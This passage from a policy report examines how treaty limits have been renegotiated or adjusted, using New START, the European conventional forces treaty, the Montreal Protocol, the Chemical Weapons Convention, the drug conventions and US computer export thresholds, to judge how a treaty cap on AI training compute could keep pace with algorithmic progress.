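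Meanwhile Russia's complaints grew. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 without belonging to the original treaty. They could join only the adapted version, which was not in force, so no treaty limited the weapons NATO could station there. Russia called an emergency conference in June 2007, and after it failed, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that December. When Russia withdrew completely in November 2023, the adapted version had been awaiting ratification for 24 years. The NATO members then suspended the original treaty.

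NATO governments had a reasonable complaint, since Russia hadn't kept its promise to withdraw its troops. But they made ratification depend on that promise, and got neither the withdrawal from Moldova nor the new limits. The old limits, designed for two alliances, stayed in force for years after one had dissolved.

### From START to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the START talks in June 1982. The Soviet delegation walked out at the end of 1983 over new American missiles in Europe, and talks resumed in 1985. START I entered into force in December 1994, twelve and a half years after the talks began.

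Its first successor, START II, was signed in 1993 but never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The second, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, limited each country to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 but had no inspections of its own.

Talks on New START opened in May 2009, seven months before START I expired. The United States and Russia did not sign the new treaty until 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, so their inspectors had no treaty to work under for fourteen months.

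Ratification took almost as long as the talks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States Senate held more than 20 hearings and consented by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two thirds required. The new limit of 1,550 deployed warheads did not apply for another seven years.

Article XV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010, World and Japan Database) required any amendment to go through ratification again, but Article XIV let the two governments extend the treaty by up to five years. They extended it only shortly before it was due to expire. The Congressional Research Service says the Obama administration briefly considered an extension in 2016 but didn't raise it with Russia. The first Trump administration wanted a broader deal that included China.

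When Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, the treaty was due to expire on 5 February. The two governments exchanged notes on 26 January, and the extension entered into force on 3 February, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021). Between those dates, Russia passed a law approving the extension. The U.S. Senate didn't vote again, because it had approved the extension clause along with the rest of the treaty in 2010.

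A compute treaty could likewise let governments change the limit by exchanging notes, which would save months of ratification. But the 2021 extension left every number unchanged, so neither country had to give anything up. Legislatures might also be less willing to approve in advance a power to change the limit itself.

The extension preserved the limits better than it preserved cooperation. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, only for withdrawal with three months' notice.

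The treaty did not provide for a second extension. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States never responded, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The next day the Kremlin said both countries recognised the need to start new talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports no concrete agreement. The United States wants China included, but China, which has just over 600 warheads, says the United States and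 Russia should first make large cuts to their arsenals of more than 5,000 each.

Finke's proposal for an AI treaty with a five-year term and a two-year extension relies on the deadline to make governments agree. Deadlines in the US-Russian nuclear treaties led to agreement in 2021, two days before expiry, but not in 2009 or 2026. If a compute limit lapsed for fourteen months, as the START inspections did, developers would have plenty of time for a large training run.

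### How long renegotiation takes

A compute limit would keep drifting out of date while governments negotiated. The last column assumes that the limit was right when the process began and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Agreement | Process began | Legal effect | Time taken | A compute limit would by then be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START extension | January 2021 | February 2021 | 8 days | 1.02 times too high |
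| New START | May 2009 | February 2011 | 1 year 9 months | about 7 times too high |
| NPT extension, with preparatory meetings | May 1993 | May 1995 | 2 years | 9 times too high |
| Border limits in the European treaty, from Russia's request | September 1993 | May 1997 | 3 years 8 months | about 56 times too high |
| START I | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 5 months | about 850,000 times too high |
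| Biological weapons protocol | January 1995 | never | talks collapsed after 6½ years | still drifting |
| Adapted European treaty | January 1997 | never | Russia left after almost 27 years | still drifting |

These are a few famous cases, and some involved writing a whole treaty, which is harder than changing one number. A compute conference with good measurements should be faster than the START talks. But even New START, which two willing governments based largely on an earlier treaty, took long enough that a compute limit would have become seven times too high.

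Provisional application could save some of this time. The European parties applied their new border limits almost a year before the change entered into force. Governments could do the same with a lower compute limit. If a legislature later refused to ratify, the old limit would return.

### Does fresh consent justify the delay?

Defenders of renegotiation argue that governments are more likely to stay in a treaty if every new obligation needs their consent. The 1995 extension is the best evidence, because the parties chose to make the NPT permanent and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The failed conferences since then are weaker evidence, because they imposed no new obligations that might have led a party to leave.

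The European treaty is evidence against the argument. Russia left after other governments had refused for years to bring into force a change that Russia had already ratified. Requiring everyone's consent protects a government from changes it doesn't want, but may also prevent changes that would persuade it to stay. A country might leave a compute treaty because others kept blocking a higher limit, even after safety research had made one reasonable.

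Negotiators can also trade across issues, which a technical board usually can't. Promises on nuclear testing and the Middle East made indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to accept in 1995. The Obama administration won Senate votes for New START partly by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. A country with few data centres might accept a lower compute limit in return for access to existing models or to medical AI.

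But the same freedom let governments tie the European limits to troops in Moldova, and tie a new nuclear treaty to China's participation. Trades are safest when each government can deliver its part at once. For example, parties to a compute treaty could exchange a lower limit for immediate access to chips.

Some evidence supports the claim that two parties negotiate faster than 190. Two governments extended New START in eight days, while a dispute between two countries helped cause a conference of 191 parties to fail. But the same two powers took more than twelve years over START I, and they have no treaty now. The 22 countries that negotiated the original European treaty signed it after only about 20 months, when the Cold War was ending and most of them wanted a deal.

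A treaty is easier to renegotiate when it has few parties, but good relations between them probably help more. A compute treaty between only the United States and China could change its limit quickly while relations were good, but if they worsened, either country could block a change while algorithms continued to improve.

None of these treaties tightened a limit when governments failed to agree. The NPT's obligations stayed the same, the old European limits remained, and New START's limits disappeared. Governments that liked these outcomes therefore had little reason to reach an agreement, which strengthens the case for a compute limit that falls by default.

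## Treaty records: votes and technical bodies

Several treaties let governments change a number or a list without unanimous agreement or ratification. The parties to the ozone treaty have done this at seven meetings, and each time the new limits bound every party within about ten months, much faster than most renegotiations. But diplomats nearly always make the decisions, and governments have been far more willing to accept such procedures for refrigerants than for weapons.

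### Commissions of two governments

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow delegated the least. New START set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission of American and Russian officials, who were supposed to meet at least twice a year. They could change the treaty's protocol, a long technical document about inspections and data exchanges, without their legislatures' approval. But both governments had to agree, and the change could not affect either country's substantive rights or obligations. The officials could decide each year how many missile tests to exchange flight data on, but they could not change the limit of 1,550 warheads.

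Either government could also stop the commission's work by staying away. Russia called off a session due to open in Cairo in November 2022, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles but did not define exactly which defences it covered. By the 1990s the United States wanted to build interceptors against shorter-range missiles, and some of these were becoming capable enough that the treaty might cover them. From late 1993, negotiators in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission worked on a line between restricted and permitted defences. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements that allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second, provided nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres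 per second or further than 3,500 kilometres.

Congress had passed a law in 1994 saying that no agreement that substantively modified the treaty would bind the United States unless the Senate approved it as a treaty. Many Republican senators wanted much broader missile defences and would rather have ended the treaty than clarified it. President Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements to the Senate. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000, but the United States left the treaty in 2002 and they never took effect.

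The technical work took nearly four years, and politics then made it worthless. A compute commission could easily have the same argument. Suppose it decided that a small model's total should include the computation used to train the larger model it had imitated. Its members might call that a counting rule, but a senator from a state with a large AI company would probably call it a new obligation.

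### What the nuclear inspectors can change

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a professional staff and a Board of Governors from 35 countries. The staff decide much of how inspections are done, including which measurements to take and how to divide their time between sites. The board can find by majority vote that a country has broken its inspection agreement, and can report the country to the UN Security Council.

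The agency has much less power to change what a country has agreed to. Its statute allows the board to add to the list of nuclear materials that count as usable in weapons. But under the standard inspection agreement, an addition affects a country only once that country accepts it. In 1997 the board approved a model for more intrusive inspections, but each government decides whether to adopt it. Brazil and Argentina, among others, have not adopted it. In 2005 the board changed the standard text to narrow an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material. It then had to ask each country with the old text to agree to the new one, and some still hadn't almost twenty years later.

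The agency has more direct control over the plutonium figure it uses to plan inspections, which no treaty fixes. In the 1970s, on expert advice, it adopted eight kilograms as roughly the amount somebody would need for a first bomb. It still uses that figure, although analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a capable designer would need far less and that the agency should use about one kilogram.

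The analysts may have been wrong, and a lower figure would have meant many more inspections on the same budget. Still, the case suggests that a technical body with the legal power to revise a number may find reasons not to, even when the evidence changes.

### Silence as consent at sea

Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed explicit acceptance from governments to take effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. When governments rewrote the convention in 1974, they introduced "tacit acceptance", which treats a government as having accepted an amendment unless it objects.

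The procedure has these steps for most technical rules:

1. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, circulates a proposal at least six months before governments consider it.
2. A committee open to all parties adopts it by two thirds of those present and voting.
3. Governments then have a period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
4. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
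5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that didn't object.

The whole process takes at least two years. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a compute limit would be nine times too high after two years. The last step is a bigger problem, because a government that objects in time keeps the old rule. This is tolerable for shipping because a ship that ignores the new rules still has to visit the ports of countries that follow them, and most owners find it simpler to comply. A training run can stay in the country that objected, so its developer doesn't face the same pressure.

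Governments used a version of this procedure in October 2008 to cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel. The limit was to fall from 4.5 per cent to 3.5 in 2012 and to 0.5 in 2020. Nobody knew whether refineries could supply enough fuel for the last step, so the governments ordered a review by 2018. The step would take effect in 2020 unless they concluded from the review that there would be too little fuel, in which case it would wait until 2025. Experts reported early, governments confirmed the 2020 date in October 2016, and the limit fell on time.

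This is a better model for a compute limit than tacit acceptance. Governments accepted a sevenfold cut eleven years before it took effect, with an expert review in between, and anyone who wanted a delay had to get a decision in favor of it. The conditional clause here could only postpone the cut, whereas those in the naval treaties let governments build bigger guns and ships.

A later proposal to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions was less successful. A majority backed it in April 2025, but before the final vote in October, the United States threatened governments that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Countries then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A country may therefore be able to block a proposal by other means even when the voting rules don't let it.

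### Adding Novichok to the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Annex on Chemicals lists the substances that governments must declare and open to inspection. Under Article XV, an ordinary amendment to the convention passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. Every government that voted for it must then ratify it before it takes effect.

Changes to the annex are simpler. Any party can propose one, and the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, has 60 days to assess the consequences. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, recommends accepting or rejecting it. The recommendation stands if no party objects within another 90 days. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference, which tries to reach consensus but can decide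 by a two-thirds majority of those voting if that fails. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the OPCW notifies them.

Without an objection, the procedure should take at most about a year, but the parties didn't complete it once in the convention's first 22 years. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022) reports that the lists stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020. Kelle, a former OPCW official, notes that published accounts had long accused Soviet scientists of investigating the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents more toxic than those on the list. The subject reached the OPCW's agenda only after somebody used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 against a former Russian spy and his daughter. A second poisoning that summer killed a woman.

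The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board then recommended considering a change to the list, but under Article XV only a government can propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so in October 2018. Russia objected and made its own proposal. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia relented after months of discussion, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. That was about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. With threefold progress each year, a compute limit would be about six times too high after 20 months.

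Even then, domestic law may have lagged. Canada co-sponsored the change, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change came into force for Canada.

Adopting the Novichok changes was still an achievement, given how divided the parties were that year. In June 2018 they had voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. *Chemical and biological security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the strain that the continuing dispute put on the organisation. On the day the conference adopted the Novichok changes, it failed to reach consensus on its budget (CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019)).

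The change was also easier than it looks, because the convention already prohibited any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Poisoning people with a Novichok was therefore already illegal, and the parties only added duties to declare and inspect. The nearest equivalent in a compute treaty would be a lower monitoring threshold, whereas lowering the compute limit would prohibit training runs that were previously legal.

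Drafters could still copy Article XV's rule that all changes to the chemical lists go through the simplified procedure. Under that rule, nobody can hold up a change by arguing that it is too important to count as technical. The 1997 missile-defence agreements had no such protection.

### Ozone: a vote that binds everyone

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that did most of the damage to the ozone layer. They expected the science to change, so they included a procedure for changing the limits.

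Under Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must review the limits at least every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year. Any government can then propose an "adjustment" under Article 2(9), which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations sends formal notice.

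The parties changed this voting rule early. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's staff at the UN Environment Programme, the original text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. That gave the biggest users most of the power. A compute treaty that weighted votes by countries' stocks of chips would do the same for the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

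Adjustments can change only the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments have often adopted both at the same meeting, so the two can be compared. The dates below come from the secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* and the official notices.

| Meeting | Adjustment in force | Amendment from the same meeting in force |
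| --- | --- | --- |
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | no amendment |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | November 1999 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | February 2002 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 | no amendment |
| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 | no amendment |

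The amendments took only a year or two longer to take effect, but at first they bound only the countries that had ratified them. The first four didn't bind every party until 2014. The fifth, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers refrigerants that warm the climate. By late 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, and the 22 that hadn't include Iran, Iraq and Qatar. A compute treaty with similar rules could adjust its limit on training quickly, but an amendment extending the limit to the computation that models use to answer questions might take decades to bind every party.

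Some of the delay in adjustments comes from paperwork. Governments adopted the Vienna adjustments on 7 December 1995, but the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) counts the six-month waiting period from a notice the UN sent about two months later. A compute treaty could start the waiting period on the day of the vote, and could also shorten it.

The adjustments were large. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a history from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), says that developed countries originally had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The London meeting changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the Copenhagen meeting brought it forward to 1996. The parties also loosened a rule slightly in Quito, where they let countries keep using small amounts of some older refrigerants for a few more purposes, such as fire protection and making rocket engines.

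The parties have never needed a vote to adopt an adjustment. The possibility of a vote probably helped, since a government that knows it will lose has a reason to settle. Opponents of extending the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty settled for this reason in 1995.

The ozone governments were adjusting a schedule that ran years into the future. If they had deadlocked at Copenhagen, the London timetable would still have ended CFCs in 2000. Seven or ten months of legal delay did little harm, because the limits kept falling in the meantime. A compute treaty built the same way would have a declining limit from the start, and its meetings would only adjust how fast it fell.

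Money helped keep poorer countries in the treaty. Developing countries could delay their first cuts by ten years, and richer ones paid into a fund for the extra costs. allAfrica reports that the parties recently agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* reports that Mostafa Tolba, who then led the UN's environmental work, called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, in which small first cuts built the confidence for larger ones. A compute treaty could offer countries money or access to chips and models, but it couldn't let any of them stay above the limit for ten extra years.

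### Drugs: experts recommend, 53 governments vote

Under the UN drug treaties, more than 180 countries have to follow decisions made by the 53 member governments of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) first convenes a committee of experts to assess how harmful and how medically useful a drug is. The WHO then sends a recommendation to the Commission, which votes on it.

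Under the 1961 convention, which covers drugs such as heroin and cocaine, a decision needs only a simple majority of the commission members voting, and it takes effect for each country when that country receives the notice. A government can ask a higher UN body for a review, but has to comply while it waits. The 1971 convention, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, requires two thirds of the whole commission, or 36 votes, and gives countries 180 days before a decision takes effect. It also lets a government with exceptional difficulties opt out of some, but not all, of the controls on a newly listed drug.

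Adding a drug to the schedules of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs can be quick when nobody disagrees. WHO's experts reviewed carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, in November 2017, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed it in March 2018. The convention also lets the commission impose provisional controls before the experts finish their review. A compute treaty could similarly allow an emergency cut to the limit, followed by a full assessment.

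Controversial cases take longer. WHO sent recommendations on cannabis in January 2019. The commission postponed its vote more than once before deciding in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, to take the drug off the list of the most dangerous substances. The United States voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against. The countries that lost accepted the result, but it changed little for them, since cannabis stayed under the convention's ordinary controls and any country could keep stricter laws. A binding list also doesn't guarantee compliance. Canada legalised cannabis for recreational use in 2018, which the convention doesn't allow, and remains a party.

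The table compares the waiting time after each kind of decision, assuming the new compute limit was right on the day of the vote.

| Procedure | Time from decision to legal effect | Limit too high by then, at threefold progress | At sixfold progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety at sea, shortest period | 18 months | 5 times | 15 times |
| Ozone adjustments, in practice | 7 to 10 months | 2 to 2.5 times | 3 to 4.4 times |
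| Chemical weapons lists | 180 days from notice | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1971 drug convention | 180 days from notice | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1961 drug convention | on receipt of notice | hardly at all | hardly at all |

Most of these delays exist because factories, shipowners or parliaments need time to adapt. AI developers would need much less.

### What an American court would enforce

A treaty change can bind the United States internationally and still have no force in an American court. The leading case arose under the ozone treaty. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol so that developed countries would stop making methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. After a deadlock in 2003, the parties granted 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which up to 7,659 could be newly made,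 and said that countries should take their existing stocks into account.

The EPA authorised the full amount of new production without subtracting the stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the whole exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that the agency had violated the parties' decisions.

The Natural Resources Defense Council lost. Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that these decisions were political commitments and "not 'law'". He reasoned that if they were law, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body or a treaty was being amended without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He thought both would raise serious constitutional questions. As an example, he described a treaty to save fuel, after which diplomats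 agree on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, and said nobody would claim that this had changed American law.

A concurring judge, Harry Edwards, called this holding "precise and limited". The court was considering decisions about how to apply an exemption, and both sides accepted that these weren't adjustments. Adjustments have a better legal footing, because when Congress wrote the ozone treaty into the Clean Air Act, it defined the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The court didn't rule on whether Congress may adopt future adjustments in advance, though a company challenging one could raise Randolph's constitutional doubts.

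Congress can also withdraw such permission, as it did for methyl bromide. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to phase out the chemical on a schedule no stricter than the treaty's as of 21 October 1998. If the parties had later tightened the schedule, the United States would have been bound by the new one, but its own law would have barred the EPA from imposing it.

If a conference lowered a compute treaty's limit by an ordinary decision, an American company might lawfully keep training up to the old limit. The treaty should therefore make each new limit part of its own text, and Congress should pass a law that either adopts future limits or orders a federal agency to impose them. Using an agency is probably safer, because an American official would then make the rule. American drug law works in roughly this way, since the Attorney General must control a drug when drug treaties require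 it.

### How much experts decide alone

On this record, technical bodies have very little power over treaty changes. The ozone panels write reports. The head of the OPCW can assess a proposal but can't make one. WHO's experts have more power, because under the 1961 convention the commission can't permanently list a drug against their advice. But the commission can ignore their recommendation to list one.

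The drug treaties let experts set a binding limit in one case. Governments must estimate each year how much of each narcotic they need for medicine, and these estimates cap what they may make or import. If a government sends no estimate, the International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of 13 experts, sets one for it. The board can't change an estimate the government has sent unless the government consents. Governments may tolerate the board's power because they can avoid it by sending their own estimates. Similarly, under a compute treaty, the technical staff's limit could take effect at each annual meeting unless the parties agree on another.

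World trade law went further in 1995, when rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, a panel of seven jurists, became binding unless every member government, including the winner, voted to reject them. Governments complied with most rulings for two decades. But the United States came to believe the jurists were exceeding their powers, and it blocked new appointments, which required consensus. By December 2019, too few jurists remained to hear a case. A compute board would need a rule that stops any single government from leaving seats empty, such as letting members stay on until they are replaced.

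### Would rivals accept such a vote?

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the ozone, shipping, chemical weapons and drug treaties. By joining, they formally accepted that other governments can outvote them, and those that lost votes on cannabis and on chemical attacks in Syria did not leave. But they have never agreed to let a majority vote decide how many of their own weapons they may keep.

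Ozone was easier to regulate by treaty than AI. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and could expect to sell them, so stricter limits were partly a business opportunity. Cheating could be detected from outside the country and did slow, repairable harm. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down and emissions fell. Secretly training a dangerous model would leave nothing in the air to measure, and discovering it six years later might be too late.

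When a majority overrules a country on something it cares about, the country tends to opt out of the decision or leave the treaty. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for a ban on commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and still hunts whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Whales have mostly done well anyway, because few other countries wanted to hunt them. A compute limit couldn't work if the two countries with the most chips opted out.

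An outvoted government might be able to avoid a change legally by withdrawing from the treaty. The chemical weapons treaty allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice, while changes to its lists take 180 days to become binding, so a party could leave before a change applied to it. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI treaty. Every government would then have time to leave before a cut to the compute limit that took six months to apply, but a cut that applied within 30 days would bind a departing government for at least three months.

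Voting rules would also do little for a treaty between two powers, since a majority of two is both of them. Adding members wouldn't change this much if each power insisted on a veto, as they would under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which places a technical body beneath a council that starts with only the United States and China. The treaty could change the limit without both powers' consent at the time only by relying on something they had accepted earlier. The sulphur limit and the ozone timetable are the most useful precedents, because in both cases the cuts went ahead unless governments agreed to change them. The United States and China could accept a falling limit at the start, let the technical staff correct its pace within a fixed range, and agree that a correction could be cancelled only by both governments together.

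## Regulatory records: computing thresholds in export controls and AI laws

Between July 1999 and January 2002, the United States raised five times the speed above which a computer needed a licence for export to China or Russia. The threshold rose from 7,000 to 190,000 million operations per second, an increase of almost fourfold a year. So a government can change a computing threshold about as fast as a compute limit might have to change. But these changes were all increases, which American computer companies wanted, and China and Russia had no say in them. The thresholds in AI laws date only from 2023, and none appears to have changed by December 2026.

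### Export thresholds since 1992

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export certain goods that have both civilian and military uses. Fast computers are among these goods because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Export thresholds are based on how many operations a computer can perform per second, whereas a compute limit would count all the operations in a training run.

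Until 2006, the export control threshold for computers was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), traces the threshold back to 195 MTOPS in 1992. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 threshold would have covered practically every computer on sale.

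| Announced or agreed | Licence needed above | Times the previous level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
| December 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new unit |
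| Several increases, 2009 onwards | 29 weighted teraflops | 39 in total |
| December 2021 | 70 weighted teraflops | 2.4 |

The levels from October 1995 on applied to a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Close allies needed no licence. Until August 2000, military buyers in the group faced a lower threshold than the civilian one shown here.

On average the threshold doubled every year from 1992 to 2002. From 2005 to 2021 it rose only about 1.3-fold a year.

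Officials often chose the next threshold by asking manufacturers what they were about to sell. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, companies expected to sell a computer of 26,000 MTOPS widely in early 2001, so the government set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. The new threshold in 2002 was 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the rating a popular server would have had with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

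This made sense for export controls, since nobody can track machines that companies sell by the tens of thousands every month. A compute limit set the same way would permit whatever developers were planning to train next.

### Waiting periods and official reviews

Congress slowed these changes in November 1997. Under the defence authorization act for 1998, the president had to send Congress a report justifying a new level and then wait 180 days. According to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing, American computer exporters supported a shorter wait. Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000.

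The act also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they shipped a fast computer to the restricted group. If any of four government departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. In August 2000 the president raised the licence threshold to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until the following February. For six months, exporters had to report sales that no longer automatically needed a licence. Parties to a compute treaty could likewise raise the limit first and the monitoring threshold later, so that they could see how developers responded.

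The president had to report whether other countries could supply similar computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. According to GAO, the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below the new level and didn't explain how any of them would affect national security. Officials had relied on a 1998 study, which stated that its researchers could not determine which countries were able to use the computers for which purposes.

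GAO made similar criticisms for years. *Export Controls* (1999) found that the government had not fully met the reporting requirements, *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the explanation incomplete. The thresholds still went up. Congress had required the president to give reasons, but poor reasons had no automatic consequence. A similar duty to publish evidence in a compute treaty would have more force if a proposed increase lapsed whenever the evidence was incomplete.

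The auditors' most serious criticism in 2000 was that revising the threshold no longer achieved much. The revisions kept up with individual machines, but a determined buyer could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS already existed when the threshold was 28,000. A compute limit faces a similar problem if developers can get the same capability by using more computation at inference.

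### Replacing the unit took longer

In 1995 a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor measure. The government then raised the MTOPS threshold five times before replacing the measure in 2006.

MTOPS overstated the performance of ordinary computers relative to specialised supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, explains in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that one class of simple operations could as much as double a computer's rating. Some of the alternatives needed more secret data from manufacturers, and others raised awkward questions of definition, such as what counts as a processor.

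The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, adds up the speeds of a computer's processors after giving each a weight:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is how many trillion high-precision operations a processor can do per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind used in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates the rating of a Cray supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary processors, each running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and doing two operations per cycle. Each processor contributes 2.6 × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00156 weighted teraflops, so the whole machine rates about 1.6, more than twice the threshold of 0.75.

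A buyer could put the same processors into 256 small servers and connect them with ordinary network cables. Under the formula, this cluster has the rating of a single server, about 0.006, however many servers the buyer adds. The new unit excluded most clusters, which was partly realistic because China already had clusters among the fastest computers in the world. But a compute treaty couldn't exclude them, because a developer could then split a prohibited training run between machines. Its limit would have to apply to the total operations on all the machines used, including those connected over the internet.

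The formula also counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. Most AI training uses less precise numbers, so a chip designed only for that work would score zero. The engineers of 2005 had little reason to worry about this, but it shows how quickly a careful definition can become outdated. A compute treaty should let its technical body propose a new unit of measurement as well as a new limit, although changing the unit should probably require the parties' consent.

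The committee that devised the formula included government and industry representatives. This gave officials expertise they lacked, but it also let regulated companies help write the formula. That would be risky under a compute treaty, because a small change in what counts as training could permit a much larger run.

Even a simple revision can leave related thresholds out of date. From the mid-1990s, computers of up to 500 MTOPS were exempt from one requirement to notify Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this number while they raised the main threshold. By then no controlled computer was slow enough for the exemption to apply. A treaty with separate thresholds for training, further training and monitoring could avoid this by setting one as the compute limit and defining the others as fractions of it.

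### Forty-two governments and one list

The United States shares much of its export control list with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The group includes Russia but not China. In 1996 it replaced CoCom, the Western committee that had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc.

A member government proposes a change to the list, and the members approve it at their annual meeting in December if nobody objects. Each government then has to write the change into its own rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) describes. Each government also decides on licences itself, so membership doesn't oblige it to refuse any particular sale.

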